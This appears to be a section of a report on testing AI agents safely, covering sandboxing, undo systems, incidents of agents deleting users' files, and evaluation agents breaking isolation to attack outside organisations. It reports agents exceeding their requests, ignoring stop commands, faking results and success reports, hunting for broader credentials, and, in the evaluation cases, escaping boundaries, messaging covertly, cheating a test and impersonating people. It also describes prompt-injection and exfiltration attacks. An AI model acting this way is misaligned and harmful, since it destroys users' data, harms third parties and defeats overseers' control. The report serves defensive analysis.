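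In a desktop test, the agent can have its own user account on the computer, with access to one folder and no saved passwords, and its own email address if it needs one. This takes work to set up, and the agent can't do jobs that depend on the user's identity. The agent may also look for other credentials if its own are too narrow. One agent in Anthropic's internal incident log hit a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. Narrow credentials offer much less protection if the agent can find broader ones on the same machine.

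### Where limits have failed

Anthropic reports that established components in its products, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up, while parts it had built itself failed. For example, three flaws in Claude Code let code from an untrusted project run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws, but they are a reason for testers to prefer widely used isolation software to a custom-built system.

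Data can also escape through a service the agent is allowed to use. An outsider showed that Cowork could be tricked into sending a user's files to an attacker through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. The network filter checked which service would receive the data, but not whose account. Anthropic now checks the account too. Letting an agent contact a service in effect lets it do everything the service allows, so before approving a website, a tester should ask what the agent could upload or publish there.

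Reviewing an agent's actions is little help if a harmful instruction appears to come from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a malicious request. The agent sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have prevented this.

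### Making mistakes reversible

A tester can also let the agent make mistakes and arrange to undo them. This matters because people often can't repair the damage. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harms were partly or wholly beyond recovery, counting only cases where public reports showed whether users recovered their data.

The YoloFS system sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem. If the agent deletes a contract from the desktop, the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk. After each command, the agent gets a summary of what changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a path that the user's rules don't cover.

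Zhong's team tested YoloFS with 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still have rejected the changes at the end. On 112 ordinary tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

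*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that decides whether to undo a command before the agent continues. They built it because the text of a command can be a poor guide to its effects. The same "clean" command may delete temporary files in one project and the only copy of the source code in another. Caper saves the state of a container, runs the command there without network access, and gives a second model a short report of what happened. If that model rejects the result, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

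On 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper, 35.3% with YoloFS and 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS because it seems to leave out the user's final review. But it shows the risk of relying on the agent to correct itself, since the agent reversed its changes in only 66 of the 102 YoloFS runs.

On a separate set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but it also lowered the share of tasks that the agent finished safely, from 57.4% with no approval system to 48.6%. Wu and colleagues warn that Caper can restore files but can't take back data once it has left the container.

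Both systems are research projects built for programming agents, and YoloFS runs only on Linux. A tester with volunteers on ordinary laptops can get much of the same benefit by giving the agent a copy of the desktop. When the agent finishes, the volunteer compares the copy with the original and chooses which changes to keep. Reviewing changes can also cause fatigue, so the software should list deletions and overwritten files first and group routine moves.

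The tester still needs a backup, because a volunteer may accept a bad change. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't write, and somebody should check that it works by restoring a few files before the test begins. The tester should keep it for several weeks after the test, because people may not notice a file is missing until they need it. Restoring the whole computer would discard the volunteer's own recent work, so the tester must be able to recover individual files.

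### What "tidy my desktop" could cost

Suppose the desktop holds a signed contract, family photographs and a shortcut to an employer's shared drive, and the user is logged in to email. In the table, each protection works as intended, and the tester uses only that one unless the row combines several.

| Configuration | What the user could still lose | What the test shows less well |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Anything the user can delete, change or send, including colleagues' files on the shared drive | Nothing, since this is unrestricted use |
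| Approval of each action | The same, if the user clicks without reading | How the agent behaves when it works for hours without a pause |
| Automatic reviewer | Whatever the reviewer misses, and files that the agent overwrites in its own folder | Which mistakes a user would have noticed |
| Operating-system sandbox, only the desktop writable, no network | The contract, the photographs and anything else on the desktop | Jobs that need the internet or changes in other folders |
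| Virtual machine with the desktop attached | The same files, and their privacy if the machine has network access | How the agent deals with the rest of a real computer |
| Virtual machine, no-delete access | The contents of any file the agent can overwrite, and track of where files were | Whether it can tell a duplicate from an original |
| Virtual machine, read-only access | No files, though private information could leak through the network | Whether it can carry out its plan and cope with its own mistakes |
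| Separate user account without email or the shared drive | Any files shared with that account | Jobs that need the user's own accounts |
| Copy of the desktop in a virtual machine, with review before changes take effect | Files whose loss the user overlooks in the review | How careful people are when they can't undo a mistake |

In every row, the agent may also send what it reads to a model on the developer's servers.

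A restriction doesn't make a test less realistic if the finished product will have it too. A developer that plans to ship the agent with a no-delete mode should test it in that mode. Tests are less informative when the developer restricts the agent tightly and then releases a version without those restrictions. If the agent couldn't delete files during testing, a clean record is almost no evidence of which files it would delete if it could.

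The tester can recover some of this information by logging refused actions, much as a stub does in an isolated test. But a refusal changes what the agent does next. Ji and colleagues found that when the usual tool for a job was missing, agents often edited the underlying files directly. A restricted test can therefore cause workarounds that wouldn't occur in normal use, and the tester has to read the log to distinguish them from what the agent tried first.

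Making changes reversible distorts the agent's behaviour least, because the agent can still delete a file and must then work without it. Reversibility may affect the volunteer more, since someone who knows that every file is safe has less reason to watch the agent.

The last configuration in the table is the best starting point for a first test with staff, with network access limited to the model connection and every refused action logged. The developer can then relax one restriction at a time, but should let the agent change the real desktop only once participants have shown that they catch wrong deletions in the review, including a few that the tester has planted.

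## How live tests go wrong on users' own machines

Agents have erased home folders, family photographs and databases while doing routine work. Few of these accidents happened in planned trials. Most happened to people using or trying out a released product, who described them on social media. Anyone planning a trial can still learn from these accidents, because agents in a trial run the same kinds of commands on volunteers' laptops, which hold the same kinds of files.

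Accidents happen in several ways, which call for different remedies. An agent may act on the wrong target, misunderstand how folders connect, do more than the user asked, or report success after a failure. It may also leak a secret or obey an attacker's hidden instructions.

### The wrong target

Around 10 July 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, lost almost all the files on his Mac. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) quotes posts in which he blames GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. On 13 July, Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, wrote that Sol had deleted his whole production database. Hours earlier, he had defended the model to colleagues and blamed Shumer for giving it full access, according to HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*.

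OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, traced most of them to a variable called HOME. It holds the address of the user's home folder, which normally contains documents, photographs and settings. The model tried to point HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

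Sottiaux's explanation doesn't cover how the two got mixed up. The agent may have run each command in a fresh session, so that a change to HOME in one command didn't carry over to the next. A clean-up command meant for the temporary folder would then have deleted the real one.

The deletions were most common when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic reviewer. In a sandbox that let the agent write only to the project folder, the same mistake would have produced an error message. Sottiaux's explanation may not cover Lemos's case, because a production database is usually on a server, not in a user's home folder.

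OpenAI had some warning. Its safety documentation for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, noted that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran simulations which suggested that Sol would take "severity 3" actions more often than its predecessor. These are actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that, according to OpenAI, instructions to be especially persistent made the problem worse. The isolated tests had revealed the general tendency, but apparently not the mistake with HOME.

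A month later, a safety test caused a similar accident. Developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that agents left so many files in /tmp, a folder for temporary data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how he asked Claude Fable to write a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and empty it afterwards. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to other models, ending with Opus 4.8.

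Opus 4.8 then checked whether the script would refuse to delete two dangerous targets, /tmp itself and Guillemot's home folder. The script identified both as dangerous. But a test normally ends by deleting whatever it created, and this clean-up step reused the variable that held the path to the home folder. The clean-up deleted 700 GB, including a week's work.

Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable, the better programmer, might have noticed the reused variable. That is speculation, and the test was unsafe whichever model wrote it, because if the script's safeguard had failed, the test itself could have deleted the home folder before the clean-up began. A test of a deletion safeguard should use a dummy folder whose loss would do no harm.

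Zhong and colleagues' study of file accidents, cited earlier for YoloFS, includes smaller versions of the same error. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Another wiped an entire drive because it misplaced quotation marks. A user who read either agent's plan would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Folders that lead elsewhere

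In September 2026, a developer called Craig asked Claude Code for eleven repairs to software that analyses past stock option prices. He told it to work on a test copy and leave the live files alone. The first ten repairs went well. The eleventh required a new copy, so the agent began by deleting the old one. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that it removed about 48,000 of Craig's files in just over 100 seconds.

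The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but leads to another folder on the same computer, in this case to the live files. The agent had written its own deletion script, with a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of shortcut. The script didn't recognise junctions, so it followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, too fast for anyone to have read what was happening and stopped it.

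The agent identified the right danger but guarded against only one form of it. The test copy was also not properly isolated, because parts of it were links to the originals. Before testing an agent on a copied desktop, a tester should replace any junctions, symbolic links and synchronized folders in the copy with real copies.

Craig used Git for version control, but the script also deleted Git's stored contents and history. Only an index of 7,221 file locations remained, without the data needed to restore the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) notes that a Git repository on the same computer is not an independent backup. Anthropic's reason for not reviewing edits inside a project folder therefore holds only if the version history survives.

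### More than the user asked

In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. According to his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent then tried to rename a folder and accidentally deleted it. The folder contained 15 years of photographs his wife had taken, including pictures of their children and friends' weddings.

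Davidov approved deleting temporary files, not the photographs. Even a careful person would probably have approved the request, because deleting temporary files is usually harmless. Davidov may never have been asked about the dangerous step, whereas many discussions of approval fatigue assume that a more attentive user would catch it.

Explicit prohibitions can fail too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a programming agent on Replit, a service for building software online. In July 2025 the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, even though the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent still had the power to delete the database, which read-only access would have taken away.

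Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model didn't follow the user's instructions. In 38 of them the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening the record of a long session (some reports involved both). A more obedient model would help only with the first problem, because a model can't follow an instruction it no longer receives.

Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the agent OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it worked properly, before connecting it to her main Gmail account in late February 2026. There it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. A real mailbox is usually much larger than a test one, so an agent working through it is more likely to lose its early instructions.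 Whether or not that happened here, testers should fill a practice mailbox with as many messages as the real one before relying on a good result.

Agents also sometimes do far more than a simple job requires. In the GitHub complaint *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger claims that Codex with GPT-6 Sol wrecked a Linux server when asked to restart it, at a cost of more than $10,000. (Systemd is the software that starts and manages a Linux system's other programs.) Nobody has independently confirmed the complaint, but Zhong's study includes similar cases. In 50 reports, the model understood the task but did too much. For example, an agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. In 76, the model pursued a different goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive.

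The table compares the four losses of personal files.

| Whose files | Permission | First warning sign | What came back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Shumer's | Apparently full access | OpenAI's simulations before release | Probably nothing, since press reports describe such losses as irreversible | His posts; OpenAI confirmed the fault without naming him |
| Sebastien Guillemot's | To write and test a clean-up script | The test used his real home folder as a target | Most of the data | His own account |
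| Craig's | To work on a copy only | None known before the deletion | No earlier versions from the damaged Git repository | His Reddit post and the logs he published |
| The Davidovs' | To organise the desktop and delete temporary files | The agent's "oops", after the deletion | Tens of thousands of files were loading when he wrote | His post |

OpenAI's statement is the only confirmation from a developer. Four articles covered Craig's case, in English, Spanish, Czech and Russian, but they all rely on the same Reddit post, so they don't corroborate one another. Nobody seems to have had an obvious reason to invent a loss, although dramatic stories attract attention. The accounts are more trustworthy about what disappeared than about why, because the users often had to work out the cause from what the agent told them.

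### False reports of success

An agent may fail to report an accident. In 68% of the cases where Zhong's team could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised. In the other 11%, it faked test results, invented steps for recovering the data, or made false claims, such as that it had fixed every bug. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

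Such a report needn't involve intent to deceive. On many systems a successful deletion command returns no output, whether it removed a temporary file or a contract, so the model sees no sign of trouble and writes the kind of message that usually follows a finished task. Deleting faulty code can even look like progress, because the error messages disappear with it. A harness that lists the files each command changed would give the model a better chance of noticing a mistake. In Craig's case the agent did notice, and began its message with "Craig, stop and read this."

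In cases where the study could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, they noticed immediately in 83%, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, most of which involved stolen credentials. The true share of harms that users notice late or never is probably higher, since people can't report a loss they haven't noticed.

If the agent's own messages are unreliable, users need other warning signs. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, contains two unverified accounts of signs that came too late. In one, a user asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder and realised it was wiping his whole C: drive only when errors appeared about files it wasn't allowed to delete. He says he lost 700 GB.

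The other user saw that his desktop icons had gone and that his Downloads folder returned an error. He took this for a display fault and restarted the computer. Afterwards his D: drive had about 420 GB free, up from 180 GB. He had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent could create files only by running Python scripts, which he found inconvenient.

A tester could run a small monitor outside the agent that counts files and measures free disk space every second, and ends the run if either changes much more than the task requires. In Craig's case, a monitor that reacted within two seconds might have limited the loss to about a thousand files. It wouldn't have helped if the agent had overwritten a single important document, so a monitor can't replace a backup.

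### Leaked secrets and hidden instructions

Zhong's team also counted leaks of secrets such as passwords, the keys that programs use to sign in to services, and files of private settings. Backups can't undo a leak. The user has to cancel the leaked password or key before someone else uses it, and can only do that if they know about the leak.

Some leaks don't depend on the model's judgment. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE reported a flaw that researchers had found in Codex (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Codex inserted the names of branches, which are parallel versions of a project, into commands without checking them properly. An attacker with access to the project could put a command in a branch name, have Codex's computer run it, and steal the access tokens of other people working on the project. OpenAI fixed the flaw and limited what the tokens can do and how long they last. The researchers showed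 only that the theft was possible.

A prompt injection works differently, because the model has to follow the attacker's instruction. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, send out private data. The user didn't have to click anything. The attack succeeded when the user asked Copilot for something else and Copilot retrieved the email in the process. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer, so they classify the case as a demonstration, although the paper that described it calls it a "real-world exploit".

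Zhong's team found prompt injection in only 21 of its 290 reports. The injected instructions were in project files, web pages and problem reports on GitHub, and some attacks gave the attacker lasting access to the computer. The count may understate the threat, because a victim is less likely to notice a successful theft than a missing folder.

Agents can also do harm when the user's request is innocent and nobody has hidden instructions for the agent to find. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested this with 300 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu computer. In some tasks the danger came from the environment, such as a website that imitated a real one to collect passwords. In others it came from the agent's own actions, such as forwarding a document that contained login details. A task counted as harmful if the agent caused the harm in at least one of three runs.

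Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0% of tasks. The rate rose to 92.7% when the same model worked in a system that divides a job among several agents, apparently because each part looked harmless by itself. When models refused, they usually did so within the first few steps, and they rarely reconsidered later. These were older models, and the designers had put a danger in every task, so the percentages don't show how often an agent would harm its user. But the results suggest that testers should look for trouble late in long sessions, after the agent has accepted the job.

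### What the collections of incidents can show

A large collection of cases can show whether the mechanism behind one case recurs in others. Zhong's team collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were problem reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The team left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing its effects.

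The team studied the consequences in the 207 reports in the first two groups. Writing to files accounted for 44% of the cases, deletion for 39% and leaks for 17%. Agents often overwrote files with placeholder text or emptied them, so a tester who watches only for deletions would miss the most common kind of damage. In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 31% of users could recover easily, 29% could recover with considerable effort, and 40% permanently lost some or all of the data.

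The team found that the harness had contributed to 218 of the 290 reports and the model to 168, with many reports in both groups. In 77 reports, the agent could use a typed command to get around a restriction on its built-in tools. Training a better model would not close such gaps alone.

Zhong's team labelled 100 reports by hand and had an agent label all 290, then reviewed the agent's labels. Choosing a category required judgment because a user's post may not show whether an instruction was ignored or lost, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

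The Agent Incident Registry covers more kinds of agent. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, for events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records. They separate *realized harm*, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from failures that someone only showed were possible.

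| How the case became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Most of the registry's analysis concerns the 336 records in which a system based on generative AI took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. This share depends mainly on what people chose to publish, so it does not measure how likely an agent's failure is to hurt someone. If security researchers added 100 demonstrations, the share would fall to about 19% without any agent becoming safer. It rose to 31% when Kumar and colleagues removed the records from the largest single source, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

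We can't tell from the registry's figures whether requiring approval prevented any harm. Harm occurred in 54% of records about fully autonomous systems and in 8% of those about systems that need approval, but the second group contains only one observed attack and one accidental failure. Nearly all the rest are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm regardless of the system.

Neither collection can show how often these agents fail, because nobody knows how many times people used them without an accident or how many accidents went unreported. Claude Code appears in 97 of Zhong's reports and Codex in 61, but that difference could reflect how many people use each product, what they use it for or how readily they complain. OpenAI may well be right to describe the GPT-5.6 deletions as extremely rare, but a handful of complaints isn't enough to prove it.

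The collections are much more useful for finding gaps in a test plan. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. An attacker triggers the failure in every InjecAgent case, but 92 of the failures in the registry involved no attacker. A developer could ship an agent that passes all of InjecAgent and still follows junctions into live folders. It would be better to turn each known accident into a simple isolated test, using a junction on the practice desktop, a file named "~" and a temporary change to HOME.

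### After an accident

The first step is to stop the agent in a way that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Yue's commands to stop had no effect, so a volunteer should have a button that ends the program and should practise using it before the trial. The volunteer should also pause cloud synchronization, because iCloud had copied the new folder arrangement by the time Davidov checked it. If a secret may have leaked, its owner should cancel it immediately, without waiting to learn whether anyone has used it.

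The user should then stop working on the computer, because new data can overwrite deleted files that are still on the disk. Restarting the computer is risky for the same reason. If the agent runs on a server or in a virtual machine, the tester should copy the disk before anyone resets the machine.

Investigators will need the logs to answer some basic questions:

- Which session caused the damage, and what exact command did it run?
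- In which folder did the command run, and which target did it receive?
- How did a name such as HOME turn into an actual address on the disk?
- Did anyone approve the command, and what did the request tell them?
- Which sandbox and permission settings were on?

The agent's own explanation can suggest where to look, but it isn't evidence, because agents sometimes make up what happened. The logs should be stored on another machine, because an agent that deletes the home folder may delete the logs too. Logs can also help restore data. Guillemot rebuilt most of his data from Git, session logs and records kept by Nix, a system for managing installed software.

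It is best to restore files to a new location first and compare them with what is left, so that an old copy doesn't replace newer work. People without a backup should ask their cloud provider the same day, because it may keep deleted files for a limited time. Apple told Davidov about an iCloud feature that keeps them for 30 days.

Researchers have begun to study how well agents can help with repairs. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which a computer is already in a harmful state. The agent might have to recover files, deal with exposed personal data or stop a malicious program. Li's team first asked people to compare written repair plans. Across 1,130 comparisons, participants generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones that would also prevent a recurrence.

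The team used these judgments to train a second model to rank the agent's proposed repair plans by how likely people are to prefer them. Human evaluators rated the resulting repairs 120 Elo points above those of the unaided agent, which means they preferred the new method in about two out of three comparisons. The new method also scored 45 points above a simpler one that used written criteria, which means evaluators preferred it about 56% of the time.

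This improvement is useful, but it doesn't mean that the agent restored everything. People also disagreed about what makes a good repair. When two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some wanted the computer working again quickly, while others might have accepted a delay to make sure nothing else was wrong. An agent should therefore let the user choose between repair plans whenever there is time.

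Li's team also assumed that something had already detected the harm, but in most of Zhong's cases the agent hadn't noticed it. Letting an agent repair a computer it has just damaged is also risky, since it may misunderstand the same folders again. A tester can let the agent propose a repair plan, try the plan on a copy of the damaged disk, and have a person check the result before changing the original.

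An agent's mistakes can affect people who weren't using it. Davidov gave the agent permission, but the photographs belonged to his wife. If an agent deletes a production database, the company's customers may lose orders or messages even if they have never heard of the agent. Everyone affected needs to know what was lost or exposed, when it happened and what they can do about it. The person running the test should tell them as soon as the basic facts are clear, even if the cause is still unknown.

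The developer should also warn everyone else running the same version with the same settings. OpenAI did this publicly in July. Slashdot quotes Sottiaux as saying the company would revise the model's standing instructions, guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. On 20 August, about five weeks later, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fixed the fault. A product with many users can't always be withdrawn for that long, but a small trial can stop. It should resume only when the developer has reproduced the accident in isolation and shown that the fix prevents it.

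## When a test meant to be isolated reaches real systems

The people who lost files in the cases above had chosen to use an agent. But in 2026, agents being tested attacked organisations that had no part in the tests, and some of the testers believed their agents had no internet access.

Most of these were tests of hacking ability, which developers run before a release to find out how dangerous a model could be. The agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the *flag*. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block hacking in the finished product, to measure everything the model can do. People outside the test are then protected mainly by its isolation from real systems.

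The boundary meant to isolate the tests failed to protect outsiders for different reasons. At OpenAI, agents broke through it. Anthropic and a partner misconfigured it, which left no boundary in place. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave their agents internet access. In every case, outsiders became part of a live test, however the test had been described in the plans.

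### A boundary that failed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Willison quotes OpenAI's description of the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal OpenAI service, but that service could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. They also used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

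OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the service and it broke down. The people who led the response didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained the message board and internet access.

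Over the next few days the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had returned to OpenAI's internal systems.

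The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most agents already had the flag but expected the grading software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the rest of the attack could not have earned them any points.

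OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented this but didn't use them in the test. It later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure in these tasks, and found that ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions could cut the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI also has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software while studying this incident.

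Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They focused mostly on 7–13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week. Their investigation therefore can't show how OpenAI handled the warnings in May, or whether its repairs are good enough.

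Other researchers have found earlier activity. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces agents' use of a public web-scanning service back to at least 6 March, including three attempts to hack providers of public data, and links at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents. A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable and colleagues, 2026), describes failed attempts against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archive. It found no sign that the agents had obtained anything that wasn't already public. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. A developer's first report of such an incident may therefore cover only part of the activity.

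### A boundary configured wrongly

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, all in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models needed no special skill to reach it.

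In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

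In August, while collecting records for an upcoming independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. The company then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real.

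To test this, Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

The two explanations are compatible. The open connection let the attacks reach real companies, and the models' reasoning helps explain why the models didn't stop sooner. Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. The false statement in the instructions probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise.

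### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. It deliberately connected its agents to the internet because they needed to download tools and it wanted to test them under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test.

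Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

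No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox or tried to. The sandbox protected AISI's other computers, as intended, but not anyone on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible without going outside it, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

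Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task to see whether they would break rules when they couldn't succeed. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs told the agents never to give up and asked for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. The problems supposedly came from FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents could visit Epoch's real website, although Epoch hadn't agreed to take part.

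On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and confidential records. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy and a way for the agents to message its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory learned of this from the agents' records and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data. Epoch hasn't independently confirmed which model they used.

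The two organisations then moved the test to a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that it was a copy, reached the real site again and got around further blocks. By then Trajectory no longer wanted the agents on the real site, so the boundary had failed. Blocking known routes to one website leaves the rest of the internet open. A closed design such as Google's Mirror Dimension, which answers the agent's web requests with generated sites, is safer because a connection to an unexpected address shouldn't leave the test.

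From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further experiments in which the agents would have internet access. The agents sent its site more than 65,000 requests. Agreeing this in advance was much fairer, because Epoch knew what was coming and whom to call. But Epoch could consent only for itself, and agents with internet access can affect many other organisations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI | Trajectory Labs |
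|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | No internet, only software packages through an internal service | No internet | A sandbox around AISI's own systems, with the internet open | None between the agents and Epoch's site, later a local copy |
| Actual access | The internet, and other agents | The internet | The internet, as planned | Epoch's real site, even after the move to a copy |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face and others | Three organisations in the first report, and more in the January case | A software maintainer and other people online | Epoch AI |
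| How it came to light | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | A search of old records | An alert about unusual outgoing data | Epoch noticed the traffic, and Trajectory read the agents' records |
| What changed | Stricter isolation and compulsory monitoring | More monitoring, and conditions for outside partners | Internet access needs a specific reason, and live monitoring is planned | A copy of the site, then Epoch's agreement, then a halt |

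### Halted tests and paused training

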